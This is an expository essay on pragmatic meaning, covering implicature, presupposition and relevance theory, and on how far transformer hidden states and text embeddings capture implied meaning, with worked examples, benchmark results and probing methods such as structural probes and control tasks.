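# Pragmatic meaning in language-model embeddings, and how prompts elicit a target discourse

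## What pragmatic meaning is, and where a language model holds information about text

Pragmatics is the study of how people use language in context to convey more than their words literally mean. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and another answers "I wore gloves". The answer is literally about clothing, but the listener understands it to mean "no".

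To reach that conclusion, the listener has to use information from outside the sentence. The question was yes-or-no, so the listener treats the remark about gloves as an answer to it. Fingerprints come from bare fingertips and gloves cover fingertips, so somebody who wore gloves the whole time probably left none. The listener is guessing that the gloves stayed on the whole time. If the speaker adds "but I took them off to open the safe", the listener no longer infers a "no", and the speaker has not contradicted himself.

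Pragmatic meaning is what an utterance conveys in context beyond its literal content. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, turn text into lists of numbers called vectors, and researchers want to know how much pragmatic meaning those vectors carry. In related work, researchers study how a prompt, the text a user gives a model, leads it to produce one kind of writing instead of another. Both areas use terms from linguistics and machine learning.

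### What speakers say and what they imply

The standard term for the unspoken "no" is "implicature", which the philosopher Paul Grice introduced in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) for something a speaker implies without saying it. He counted as "said" only what the words conventionally mean once the hearer knows who "he" refers to, when the speaker spoke and which sense of an ambiguous phrase applies. In his example, A asks B how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and B replies that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. B has said only that the friend has not been to prison. B may have implied that the friend gives in easily to temptation, or that the colleagues are treacherous, and A may well have to ask which.

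A speaker can cancel an implicature, as the safe-opener did. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she answers "I have to work", which implies that she isn't. If she had added that she might be able to leave early, she would not have implied this. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same answer would have implied only that she was going to work. Similarly, "I wore gloves" implies no after "Did you leave fingerprints?" and yes after "Did you dress for the cold?" Nobody can tell which answer is meant from those three words alone, and this limits where in a language model the implied answer could be.

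Some implicatures depend much less on context. "Some athletes smoke" implies in a wide range of conversations that not all of them do, though a speaker can cancel this by adding "in fact, all do". Grice called these generalized implicatures. The meaning of a particular word fixes a conventional implicature. Someone who says that the queen is English and therefore brave implies that her bravery follows from her being English, and can't withdraw that while keeping the "therefore". A system that learns from huge amounts of text could plausibly learn the link between "some" and "not all" from the words themselves, but the words would help it much less in the gloves case.

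A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The usual test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question. "China hasn't stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" both still presuppose the earlier stockpiling, whereas mere entailments do not normally survive such changes. Presuppositions are also harder to cancel than implicatures. A speaker who says that the knave stole most of the tarts implies that he didn't steal them all, but can cancel this by adding "in fact, all of them". The speaker can't acceptably add that there was no knave. A presupposition can be denied when the sentence is negated, as in "It wasn't the knave who stole the tarts, because there is no knave."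 Many presuppositions have a visible trigger such as "stop", "know" or "the", so success with them is weak evidence that a model can handle a case like the gloves.

A speech act is what somebody does in speaking, such as promising, warning or asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* separates the content of an utterance from its force. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat, all with the same content. Differently worded sentences can also have the same content but differ in force, as "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" do. In the gloves exchange, the opening question could be a detective's accusation or an accomplice's nervous check, with identical wording.

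### How hearers work out the rest

Grice's explanation starts from the idea that conversation is a joint activity. Under his Cooperative Principle, people expect each other to contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point. He filled this out with maxims in four categories:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
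- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, be orderly.

The hearer can then reason: "He said he wore gloves. I have no reason to think he has stopped cooperating. His remark would be irrelevant to my question unless he believed he left no fingerprints. He knows I can see this, and he has done nothing to stop me concluding it. So he means 'no'." Speakers can also break a maxim so openly that the hearer looks for a reason. In a well-known example from Grice, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and his attendance at tutorials. By giving so little information, the teacher implies that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

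The theory has well-known difficulties. The gloves case depends almost entirely on Relation, and Grice admitted that the maxim's short formulation "conceals a number of problems", including what kinds of relevance there are and how relevance shifts during a conversation. The reasoning also predicts too many implicatures. If "some" implies "not all" because the speaker could have made the stronger claim and didn't, it should also imply "not several", which speakers rarely mean. And people understand implicatures from speakers who are plainly not cooperating. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and he answers "I took my mother to the hospital that day". He implies that he wasn't there, and he may be hoping to mislead the whole courtroom. A burglar who tells a detective "I wore gloves"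 is in much the same position.

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, keep the idea that hearers infer intentions but drop the Cooperative Principle and the maxims. They define relevance as a property of anything a mind can process, including the sight of a late train. An input is more relevant when it has a greater cognitive effect and takes less effort to process. Cognitive effect means the worthwhile conclusions a person can draw from the input. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, rings her host to ask about the menu. The host could truthfully tell her that they are serving meat, that they are serving chicken, or that either they are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. "Chicken" is more relevant than "meat" because it implies everything "meat" implies and more. It is more relevant than the arithmetical version because Mary can draw the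 same conclusions with less effort.

On this account, a hearer considers interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first one that is as relevant as he had a right to expect. Wilson and Sperber give an example in which Peter asks whether John has paid back the money he owed, and Mary answers, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter expects an explanation, which helps him work out that "he" is John, that the bank is a financial one, not a riverbank, and that John could not repay because he had no cash. He works these out in parallel, so inference shapes even the explicit part of the message. The gloves exchange would work the same way. The listener wants to know about fingerprints, and the fact about gloves that comes to mind most easily in that context is that they prevent fingerprints, so the listener infers "no" and stops searching.

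So relevance in Grice's theory is a standard that hearers expect cooperative speakers to meet, while for Wilson and Sperber it reflects how human attention works in general. The second view better explains the burglar and the defendant, since even a liar wants the audience to find his words worth processing. But it makes relevance hard to measure, because Wilson and Sperber describe relevance as comparative rather than quantitative and accept that it can be clearly compared only in some cases. For language models, I suspect the choice between the theories matters less than what they have in common. Both treat literal meaning as one input among several, alongside the question, some facts about gloves and an expectation about the speaker, and a vector that carries the implied "no" has to combine these inputs somehow.

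### Register and links between sentences

Some properties belong to a whole stretch of text. One is register, which Biber and Conrad define in *Register, Genre, and Style* as a variety of language associated with a particular situation of use, including its purposes. For example, "ok, see ya later" is an ordinary way to end a conversation but would be almost inconceivable at the end of a textbook. Analysts can count the features that make up a register. Conversation is full of "I", "we", "you" and questions because two people are talking to each other about their own lives. A news reporter has less reason to use these because the report addresses nobody in particular. Such features occur throughout a text, whereas the conventional opening of a letter occurs only once, and Biber and Conrad assign it to genre. Somebody who asks a model for a news report wants a target discourse, which is a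 kind of text with its own purpose, audience and conventions. Register is the part of the target discourse that is easiest to measure.

A discourse relation is the link between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or example. Zeldes (2026), in *DiscoExplorer*, illustrates this with "Kim left when Jin arrived. Jin is upset now." The word "when" marks a relation of time, but readers also gather that Jin is upset because Kim left, though no word marks the cause. In the Penn Discourse Treebank, a large collection of English text with labelled relations, Zeldes finds that concessions and conditions mostly come with an explicit connective, while causes more often go without one. An unmarked cause resembles an implicature because the reader has to supply something. But the reader supplies only the link between two things the text states, whereas in the gloves exchange the reader has to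 supply the "no" itself.

### From the words to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Suppose a model receives the gloves exchange followed by the words "which means" and has to predict what comes next.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a fixed vector for each token, called the token embedding, which is often thousands of numbers long. If "gloves" is a single token, it gets the same vector here as in a knitting pattern.

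The layers then revise the vector at each position, and the revised vector is the hidden state for that token at that layer. Information moves between positions through attention. For the token at position i, an attention head computes a weight for each position j that it can draw on:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here q and k are vectors of length d that the head computes from the hidden states with learned matrices, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, also computed from the hidden states, and the layer adds the result to the state at position i. A layer has many heads, each with its own matrices. A feed-forward network then transforms the state at each position separately, and the layer adds the result to that state.

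In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "fingerprints" therefore contains no information about the gloves, which come later, while the state at "gloves" can contain information about the fingerprints. (Some models, such as BERT, attend in both directions.) After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score per token in its vocabulary, then applies a softmax to turn those scores into next-token probabilities.

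Ruis and colleagues built their test on this last step. They completed an exchange once with "which means no" and once with "which means yes", and counted the model as correct if it gave the coherent version the higher likelihood. The best model they tested, GPT-4, came within about four percentage points of the human average of 86%. They scored GPT-4 on the word it produced because they had no access to its likelihoods. Tests like this measure only a model's output, so they don't show where in the network the answer formed or whether the model reached it by anything like the reasoning above.

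The same researchers also put between 1 and 30 worked examples before the new exchange, such as "Are you having fun?" answered by "Is the pope Catholic?", which means yes. A prompt with a few worked examples is called a few-shot prompt. In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour that comes from examples or instructions in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Because the weights stay fixed, the examples can affect the model's answer only by changing the hidden states at later positions.

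### Three things called an embedding

Researchers use "embedding" to mean a token embedding, a hidden state, or a text embedding, which is a vector that represents a whole passage. Whether embeddings carry pragmatic meaning depends on the kind of embedding.

| Vector | What it represents | Does the earlier question affect it? | Could it carry the implied "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | One token, before any context | No | No |
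| Hidden state | One token at one layer, with context mixed in | Yes, once attention has acted | Yes |
| Text embedding | A whole passage | Only if the passage includes the question | Possibly, depending on training |

Token embeddings can't hold the pragmatic meaning of an answer because they don't change with context. The vector for "gloves" is the same after the question about fingerprints as after the one about the cold, so it contains nothing that distinguishes the two answers. It may well contain information that the inference uses, such as an association between gloves and hands.

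Text embeddings are the vectors used in much of modern document search. A typical model produces one by averaging the hidden states of a passage, or by taking the state at a single chosen position. Its developers train it to give similar passages vectors that are close together, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. What the embedding captures therefore depends on which passages count as similar in the training data. If pairs count as similar because they share a topic, "I wore gloves" will end up near other sentences about gloves, and training won't penalize the model for discarding the implied answer. Next-word prediction shapes hidden states differently, because predicting the next word sometimes requires that answer.

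### Probes, patching and steering

The simplest way to look for information in hidden states is a linear probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on them while leaving the model itself alone. For the gloves case, the researcher would collect many exchanges, some implying no and some implying yes, run them through the model and save the hidden state h at one layer and position. The probe computes

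score = w · h + b

where w is a vector of learned weights and b a learned constant. A positive score counts as "no" and a negative one as "yes". Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see the idea. If exchanges that imply no have states around (3, 1) and those that imply yes have states around (1, 1), then w = (1, 0) and b = −2 give scores of 1 and −1, and the probe separates them.

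High accuracy on exchanges outside the training set shows that the information is present in a form that a linear classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned something cruder than the implicature, such as which words are more common in answers that imply no. Pairing one answer with different questions, as with the gloves and the cold, guards against this. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the information could be present in a form that no linear probe can extract.

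Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. The researcher runs the model on "Did you leave fingerprints?" / "I wore gloves" and saves the hidden states. In the second run, the question is "Did you dress for the cold?" and the answer is the same, but partway through the researcher replaces one hidden state with its counterpart from the first run. If the prediction moves from "yes" towards "no", the hidden state at that layer and position has a causal effect on the output. Patching the final position after the last layer is uninformative, because that vector alone determines the prediction and the patch always carries it over. An effect at "gloves" in a middle layer would be much more informative. However, the patch replaces everything in the hidden state, including the topic of fingerprints, so researchers need further comparisons to attribute the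 effect to the implied answer.

Steering changes the output by adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model generates text. A common choice is the difference of means:

v = (mean h for exchanges that imply no) − (mean h for exchanges that imply yes)

With the two-dimensional numbers above, v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), and adding it to a "yes" state of (1, 1) gives (3, 1), a typical "no" state. In practice, the researcher multiplies v by a strength, and too large a strength tends to garble the text. If steering makes the model treat ambiguous answers as refusals or denials, then adding v can change the model's behaviour. This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show that the model relies on v without steering, and v might only make the word "no" more likely everywhere. A more direct test of reliance is to remove the component along v from the hidden states and check whether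 the model starts to misread exchanges it used to get right.

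## What text-embedding models keep of implied meaning

Search engines, and many chatbots that look things up, store one vector per passage and rank passages by comparing vectors. Later steps can't use anything the vector leaves out, so it matters whether a text-embedding model keeps the implied "no" in the gloves exchange or only the topic of gloves.

### From hidden states to one vector

Developers usually start with a pretrained transformer and pool its hidden states into a single vector, either by averaging them or by taking the state at one position. With models like BERT, that position is often a special marker at the start of the text. With generative models, it is often the last position, which is the only one that can draw on the whole passage. *CardioEmbed* (2025), a model for cardiology texts, uses the last position, as does *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a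 family of general-purpose models.

Next comes contrastive training. Each training example has an anchor text, a positive text that should end up close to it, and several negatives that should end up further away. The formula for the cosine, the usual measure of closeness, is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

If s⁺ is the anchor's cosine with the positive and each s⁻ its cosine with a negative, the loss in its simplest form is

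loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) ]

The temperature τ is a small constant that magnifies differences between the cosines. The loss is near zero when the positive scores well above every negative.

Suppose a model gives each passage three numbers. The first tracks wording about fingerprints and gloves, and the second wording about a safe. The third is positive if the speaker conveys that there are no prints and negative if they convey that there are some.

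| Passage | Vector | Cosine with the first passage |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves." | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I lost my gloves." | (3, 0, −1) | 0.8 |
| "Nobody will find my prints on the safe." | (0, 3, 1) | 0.1 |

A search with the first passage would rank the passage about the lost gloves, which implies the opposite, far above the sentence about the safe. Training could fix this. With the first passage as the anchor, the safe sentence as the positive, the gloves passage as the negative and τ = 0.1, the loss is −log[e¹ / (e¹ + e⁸)], or about 7. If training moves the anchor to (1, 0, 3), the gloves passage to (1, 0, −3) and the safe sentence to (0, 1, 3), the anchor's cosine with the gloves passage falls to −0.8, its cosine with the safe sentence rises to 0.9, and the loss falls almost to zero.

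Developers rarely train on examples like that. A more typical positive would be a paraphrase, such as "Did you leave any fingerprints?" "I had gloves on", with the vector (3, 0, 1). A typical negative would be an unrelated sentence about baking, with a cosine of 0. With these examples, the loss is already about 0.00005. If the model set the third number to zero in every passage, the loss would not change, and the passages about worn gloves and lost gloves would have identical vectors.

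### Why the usual training pairs reward shared wording

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most training data for embeddings has this weakness. Search datasets pair a question with a passage that answers it, and the two normally share a topic and many words. Similarity datasets mostly reward paraphrase. In entailment datasets, many pairs differ only in wording or grammar. For example, one sentence describes a boy jumping on a skateboard and the other describes him doing a trick on it. Implicatures fit entailment datasets especially badly because a speaker can cancel them. A strict annotator would say that "I wore gloves" does not entail "I left no fingerprints", so the pair would never serve as a positive example.

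Data cleaning can make this worse. Zhang and colleagues generated about 150 million synthetic pairs, then selected about 12 million with a cosine above 0.7 for a second stage of training. The gloves and the safe, at 0.1, would not qualify. The training loss also ignores any negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive, because it may be an unlabelled correct match. This precaution is sensible, but in the example above it would remove the lost gloves, the only negative that could teach the model the difference.

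As expected, models trained for search favour documents whose wording matches the query. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores over 250 queries. For a query about when Seyhun was born, the models scored a document that spelled the name "Seyhun" higher than one that spelled it "Seyhoun", though both gave the date. When a document without the answer combined several features that the models favour, they ranked the document with the answer above it less than 10% of the time. Training on labelled search data still had some benefit, since the Dragon models, which were trained this way, scored a sentence higher when it contained the answer, while the original Contriever, trained without labels, did not.

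### Sun and colleagues' tests

Sun and colleagues tested 14 embedding models on seven datasets, by their count, grouped into three tiers. The utterance tier covers implicature, presupposition, and reference and deixis (words like "here" that depend on the situation), all from the Pragmatics Understanding Benchmark (PUB). In the speaker tier, models had to detect stance towards Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Bernie Sanders. The society tier has two datasets on hate speech and social bias and one on the political leaning of news articles.

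These datasets weren't designed for embeddings, so the researchers adapted them. For most tasks they followed the standard Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which trains a simple classifier on the vectors, much like a probe. For agreement detection they compared the vectors of two utterances. For five PUB tasks they embedded the question together with its text, embedded each possible answer separately, and chose the closest answer, without training a classifier.

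They compared the models with random guessing and with a "bag of tokens", which records which tokens a text contains but not their order. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Dataset | Random | Bag of tokens | S-BERT | Best model | Best model's lead over bag of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature (10 tasks) | 48.5 | 56.5 | 61.7 | Linq-Mistral, 80.3 | 23.8 |
| Presupposition (2 tasks) | 54.1 | 75.3 | 72.8 | Linq-Mistral, 87.7 | 12.4 |
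| Reference and deixis (2 tasks) | 38.8 | 48.2 | 55.7 | Linq-Mistral, 70.4 | 22.2 |
| Stance | 51.3 | 73.4 | 72.9 | OpenAI-Large, 83.7 | 10.3 |
| Implicit hate speech | 27.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 | OpenAI-Large, 67.1 | 7.5 |
| Social bias | 59.2 | 80.7 | 81.8 | OpenAI-Large, 85.4 | 4.7 |
| Political leaning | 34.5 | 41.6 | 47.9 | E5-Mistral, 71.5 | 29.9 |
| Average | 44.8 | 62.2 | 64.8 | GTE-Qwen, 75.2 | 13.0 |

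OpenAI-Large, at 75.0, came just behind GTE-Qwen on average.

Sun and colleagues conclude that even the best embeddings bring "only marginal improvements over simple lexical baselines". This is fair for the smaller models built on encoders like BERT, whose average scores beat the bag-of-tokens baseline by 2.6 to 7.6 points. But it is hard to reconcile with the larger models' results. GTE-Qwen makes about a third fewer errors than the baseline, and on implicature Linq-Mistral makes less than half as many. The claim works better if the gains are called small relative to those on MTEB's ordinary classification tasks, where the same models beat the baseline by much more.

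Some of the datasets also leave little room for improvement. One of the five social-bias tasks is to detect whether a post has sexual content, which seldom depends on implied meaning, and the bag of tokens gets 92.0% on it.

The appendix gives scores for individual tasks. On PUB's sarcasm task, the bag of tokens scores 12.5%, against 51.0% for random guessing. The random score suggests that there are two possible labels. If so, reversing the bag of tokens' answers would make it right 87.5% of the time. This low score looks more like an artefact of the task's setup than a lack of information in the words. Without that task, Linq-Mistral's lead on implicature shrinks from 23.8 points to 20.3, which is still large.

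*On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, describes another task, in which the model gets a premise containing a trigger such as "some" and must judge whether a hypothesis follows. The bag of tokens scores 86.0% on this task, and nine of the 14 models do worse, including OpenAI-Large at 83.1%. On one presupposition task, nine models score exactly 85.2%. The most likely explanation is that their classifiers gave the most common answer every time, in which case the score doesn't measure whether the models capture presupposition.

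### Do the better models rely on conventional cues?

Sun and colleagues suspect that the successes come mostly from "conventionalized" cases, in which particular words or phrasings regularly accompany the implied meaning. A model could learn this association without inferring what is implied. They did not run an experiment to distinguish learned association from inference, but their appendix contains some relevant evidence.

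Telling direct replies from indirect ones seems to depend largely on surface cues, since the bag of tokens scores 81.2% and GTE-Qwen 100%. Figurative language is a more revealing test because the model has to pick the closest interpretation without a trained classifier. With no hint, Linq-Mistral scores 88.6% while the bag of tokens is at chance, so Linq-Mistral must be using more than shared words. With a contrastive hint, Linq-Mistral drops to 61.4% and the bag of tokens to 32.7%, well below chance. The hint's wording seems to resemble the wrong answer and to mislead even the best models.

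Two tasks about what a reply to a question implies come closest to the gloves exchange. In one, the input is only the exchange, and in the other it also includes the implied meaning. Adding the implied meaning raises S-BERT's score from 72.4% to 83.1%, while OpenAI-Large scores 87.7% on both tasks and Linq-Mistral drops from 89.3% to 88.6%. This is what one would expect if the larger models' vectors already contained most of the added information. But on a task that involves choosing the implied meaning from a list, without a trained classifier, the best score is 56.0%, compared with 24.9% for guessing. So the vectors seem to contain the implied meaning, but it seems to have little effect on which vectors are close together, and search depends on that closeness.

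### Newer models and models that take instructions

None of those 14 models came out in 2025 or 2026. Sun and colleagues also ran them with default settings and without task-specific instructions, though several of the models accept such instructions. Instruction-following embedders began in 2023 with InstructOR, which joins an instruction to the text before embedding it. InBedder (2024) treats the instruction as a question and generates an answer while producing the vector. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) points out that both methods have to embed the whole collection again for each new instruction. The Qwen3 models avoid this by adding the instruction only to the query.

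Instructions can help a good deal. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 107 expressions that can be literal or idiomatic, such as "break the ice". A figurative query should find texts with the same meaning, even if they don't contain the idiom, and not texts about actual ice. The main score is R-Precision. If 60 documents are relevant, it is the share of the top 60 results that are relevant. An instruction that pointed out the expression and asked for its meaning in context raised scores by 11.2 points on average. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, from 2025, rose from 25.1 to 31.8.

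It rose further, to 49.5, when the researchers made the query's vector from only the hidden states of the idiom's tokens. Those states must therefore have held some of the meaning that was lost when the model condensed the full query into one vector. In real searches nobody marks the important words, and idioms are among the most conventional kinds of non-literal meaning, so the gloves example ought to be harder.

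Instructions have much less effect when they conflict with topic. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested queries for arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Removing the stance word from the query changed the similarity to those arguments by only 0.036 on average. Contrastive training with wrong-side arguments as negatives cut this error to 2%, but it also raised the share of results about other claims from 5.6% to 12.9% on one validation set, which the researchers call "topical collapse". A more varied mix of negatives, including some arguments rewritten to reverse their stance, undid part of this increase. The smaller BGE-Large could not match both topic and stance, and its stance errors nearly doubled when it was trained to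 stay on topic.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, found an even simpler failure. They told eight models, some released in 2026, to retrieve the answer to a question, and added a paraphrase of each question to the texts being searched. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, this reduced the share of questions for which Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the right paragraph first from 72.4% to 1.4%, because the model usually returned the paraphrase. In an ordinary test without paraphrases, a string of random keystrokes was among the best instructions for one of the strongest models.

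Their diagnosis fits the worked example. Developers take negatives from the documents, so training hardly ever penalizes a model for matching a question with a similar question. When Myntti and colleagues included paraphrased questions among the negatives, the score with paraphrases present rose from 1.4% to 47.0%, while the score on ordinary search barely fell, to 70.6%. The same training without those negatives didn't produce this improvement. This is good evidence that the training examples cause much of the problem, though the experiments tested the relation between a question and its answer, not implicature itself.

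### What should a text embedding represent?

Sun and colleagues want developers to make implied meaning an explicit goal and to train on examples with similar wording but different implications. They consider two objections. Some argue that topic and wording are enough for most search and clustering, so capturing deeper meaning adds computation for little benefit. Others argue that generative models are better suited to implied meaning because they can reason about context, and that embeddings should stay general and require little computation. Sun and colleagues reply that embeddings are often used to select the texts a generative model receives. If an embedding loses a speaker's stance or intent, the relevant passage may never reach the generative model, even if that model could have interpreted it correctly.

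*ImpliRet* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which the documents only imply the facts needed to answer the queries. For example, the query "Who was in the UK?" should retrieve a message saying that Lenna was at Big Ben. The best retriever scored 14.9 out of 100 on nDCG@10, a standard measure of ranking, and simple word matching scored 12.2. Yet when three generative models received only the right document, they produced, on average, 82% to 93% of the words in the correct answer. This supports leaving the inference to generative models, but a system that relied on those retrievers would rarely have given them the right document. Giving a model more documents is only a partial remedy, because GPT-o4-mini's score fell from 93% to 56% with 30 documents, although newer models would probably do better.

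Even with better training, a single document vector couldn't capture every implication that a later reader might care about. Search systems normally compute this vector before receiving a query, and an instruction attached to the query can't restore what the vector omits. Sparacino and colleagues' results suggest that even topic and stance compete for space in smaller models.

A compromise is to have a generative model state a text's implications and then embed the result. Hoyle, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) did this with short propositions in *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations*. From "Build the wall!" a model might generate the proposition that illegal immigration should be stopped. On one set of arguments, adding the implied propositions raised the correlation with human similarity judgments from 54.0 to 58.8. Propositions meant to restate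 only the explicit content raised it slightly more, to 60.0, so some of the benefit probably came from simpler wording. On STS-B, a standard similarity test, the implied propositions lowered the correlation from 83.4 to 77.6, so a developer who judged embeddings by that test would have rejected the method.

*AntEmbed* (2026) describes several newer embedders that write out a chain of reasoning before producing the vector, which makes implicit intent explicit but takes more computation. For most uses this seems better than relying on a single pass to preserve every implication, since a system can reason about each document once and store the result. The passage must still contain the context that the implication depends on. If the system splits a conversation so that "Did you leave fingerprints?" is in one passage and "I wore gloves" is in the next, reasoning about the second passage alone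 will not recover the implied "no".

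## How transformers represent relations within and between sentences

To work out that "I wore gloves" means "no", a model needs to identify who wore the gloves and how that statement relates to the question before it. Identifying who wore them depends on syntax, the grammatical relations within a sentence. The link between the statement and the question resembles a discourse relation. Syntactic and discourse relations are easier to test for than implicatures because linguists have large collections of text annotated with them.

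### How attention follows grammar

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a web article on one of the main methods, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". After processing "store", a model has to predict a verb that agrees with "chef" rather than with the nearer noun, "store". If the sentence had begun "The chefs", the verb would have to be "were". The hidden state at "store" therefore has to include information from "chef".

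Attention can bring information from an earlier noun to the current position. Suppose a head has learned to match the current position with a noun that still needs a verb. At "store", its scores might be 4 for "chef", 1 for "store" and 0 for each of the other five tokens. After the softmax, "chef" gets 88% of the weight and "store" 4%, so nearly everything the head adds to the state at "store" comes from "chef".

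These numbers are invented, but heads like this exist. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 studies of syntax in transformers, notes that earlier reviews found heads specialized in particular grammatical relations. It also describes an experiment in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà located a mechanism in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, that makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they shifted the mechanism's activity on Spanish sentences towards its activity on English ones, the predicted Spanish verb switched between singular and plural. The two languages therefore seem to share at least part of the mechanism.

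### The structural probe

A basic linear probe reads one label from one hidden state. Grammar is harder to read this way because it relates words to each other. Linguists often draw a sentence's grammar as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In the chef sentence, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links from "was", through "chef", "ran" and "to".

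Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a linear map B that turns hidden states into these distances:

d_B(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to minimize the average of |d_tree(i, j) − d_B(i, j)| over many sentences with known trees. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and the third is the word's position in the sentence. Let "chef" be (1, 0, 2), "store" (1, 1.73, 7) and "was" (0, 0, 8), and let B keep only the first two numbers.

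| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| chef, was | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| chef, store | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| store, was | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Before the map is applied, "was" is closest to its neighbour "store", but afterwards it is closest to its subject, "chef". Squaring the distances matters because the step from "was" to "chef" is at right angles to the step from "chef" to "store", so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up, just as links add up along a path. To recover a whole tree, researchers connect all the words using the shortest total distance, then count how many of the true links they found.

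Hewitt and Manning found such maps for BERT and for ELMo, an older model that isn't a transformer, but not for simpler baselines. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) later trained structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large and found them biased towards links between nearby words. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For very deeply nested words, the probes did no better than raw distances between hidden states. A word's predictability made little difference, which suggests that the probes do more than pick up common word pairs. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that accuracy also varies widely between types of grammatical relation.

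### Control tasks

A probe can also score well without the model representing grammar at all. With enough training data, a flexible probe could learn the grammar itself and use the hidden states only to identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "chef" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as an adjective. A language model has no reason to represent these labels. The probe has to identify each word and memorize its label. The measure they defined is

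selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For grammatical links, the control task attached each word at random to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, again with the same choice every time. These are their results on ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
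| Parts of speech, small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links, small neural network | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The neural network found more true links than the simpler bilinear probe, but it did even better on arbitrary ones, so its 92.3% score is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparisons between layers can also mislead. The linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because it made individual words easier to recognize.

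*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks test only memorization and don't much resemble language, because a word like "love" always gets the same label even though it can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Replacing the trained model with a randomly initialized one lowered control accuracy substantially, so it also depends on the hidden states. Selectivity is still useful for choosing between probes, but it isn't a clean measure of how much grammar a model represents.

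Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, checked whether a probe had merely learned the annotation scheme it was trained on by looking for distinctions the scheme doesn't make. They compared questions such as "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The scheme places the embedded subject ("him" or "he") one link from its verb in all three, so a probe that had learned only the scheme should put the subject and verb equally far apart in each. In all 13 models tested (1 to 27 billion parameters), the distance was shorter in the "think" questions than in the "see" questions, and longer in the "expect" questions than in the "see" questions, at most layers.

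Chen and Chin's results fit a theory in generative grammar on which a clause with a tensed verb forms a tighter unit. The differences were modest, about 5 to 20% of the usual distance. Chen and Chin also swapped the internal representation of the main verb between questions. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the two pairs of words they measured in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. They did not test whether the distinction affects what the models write.

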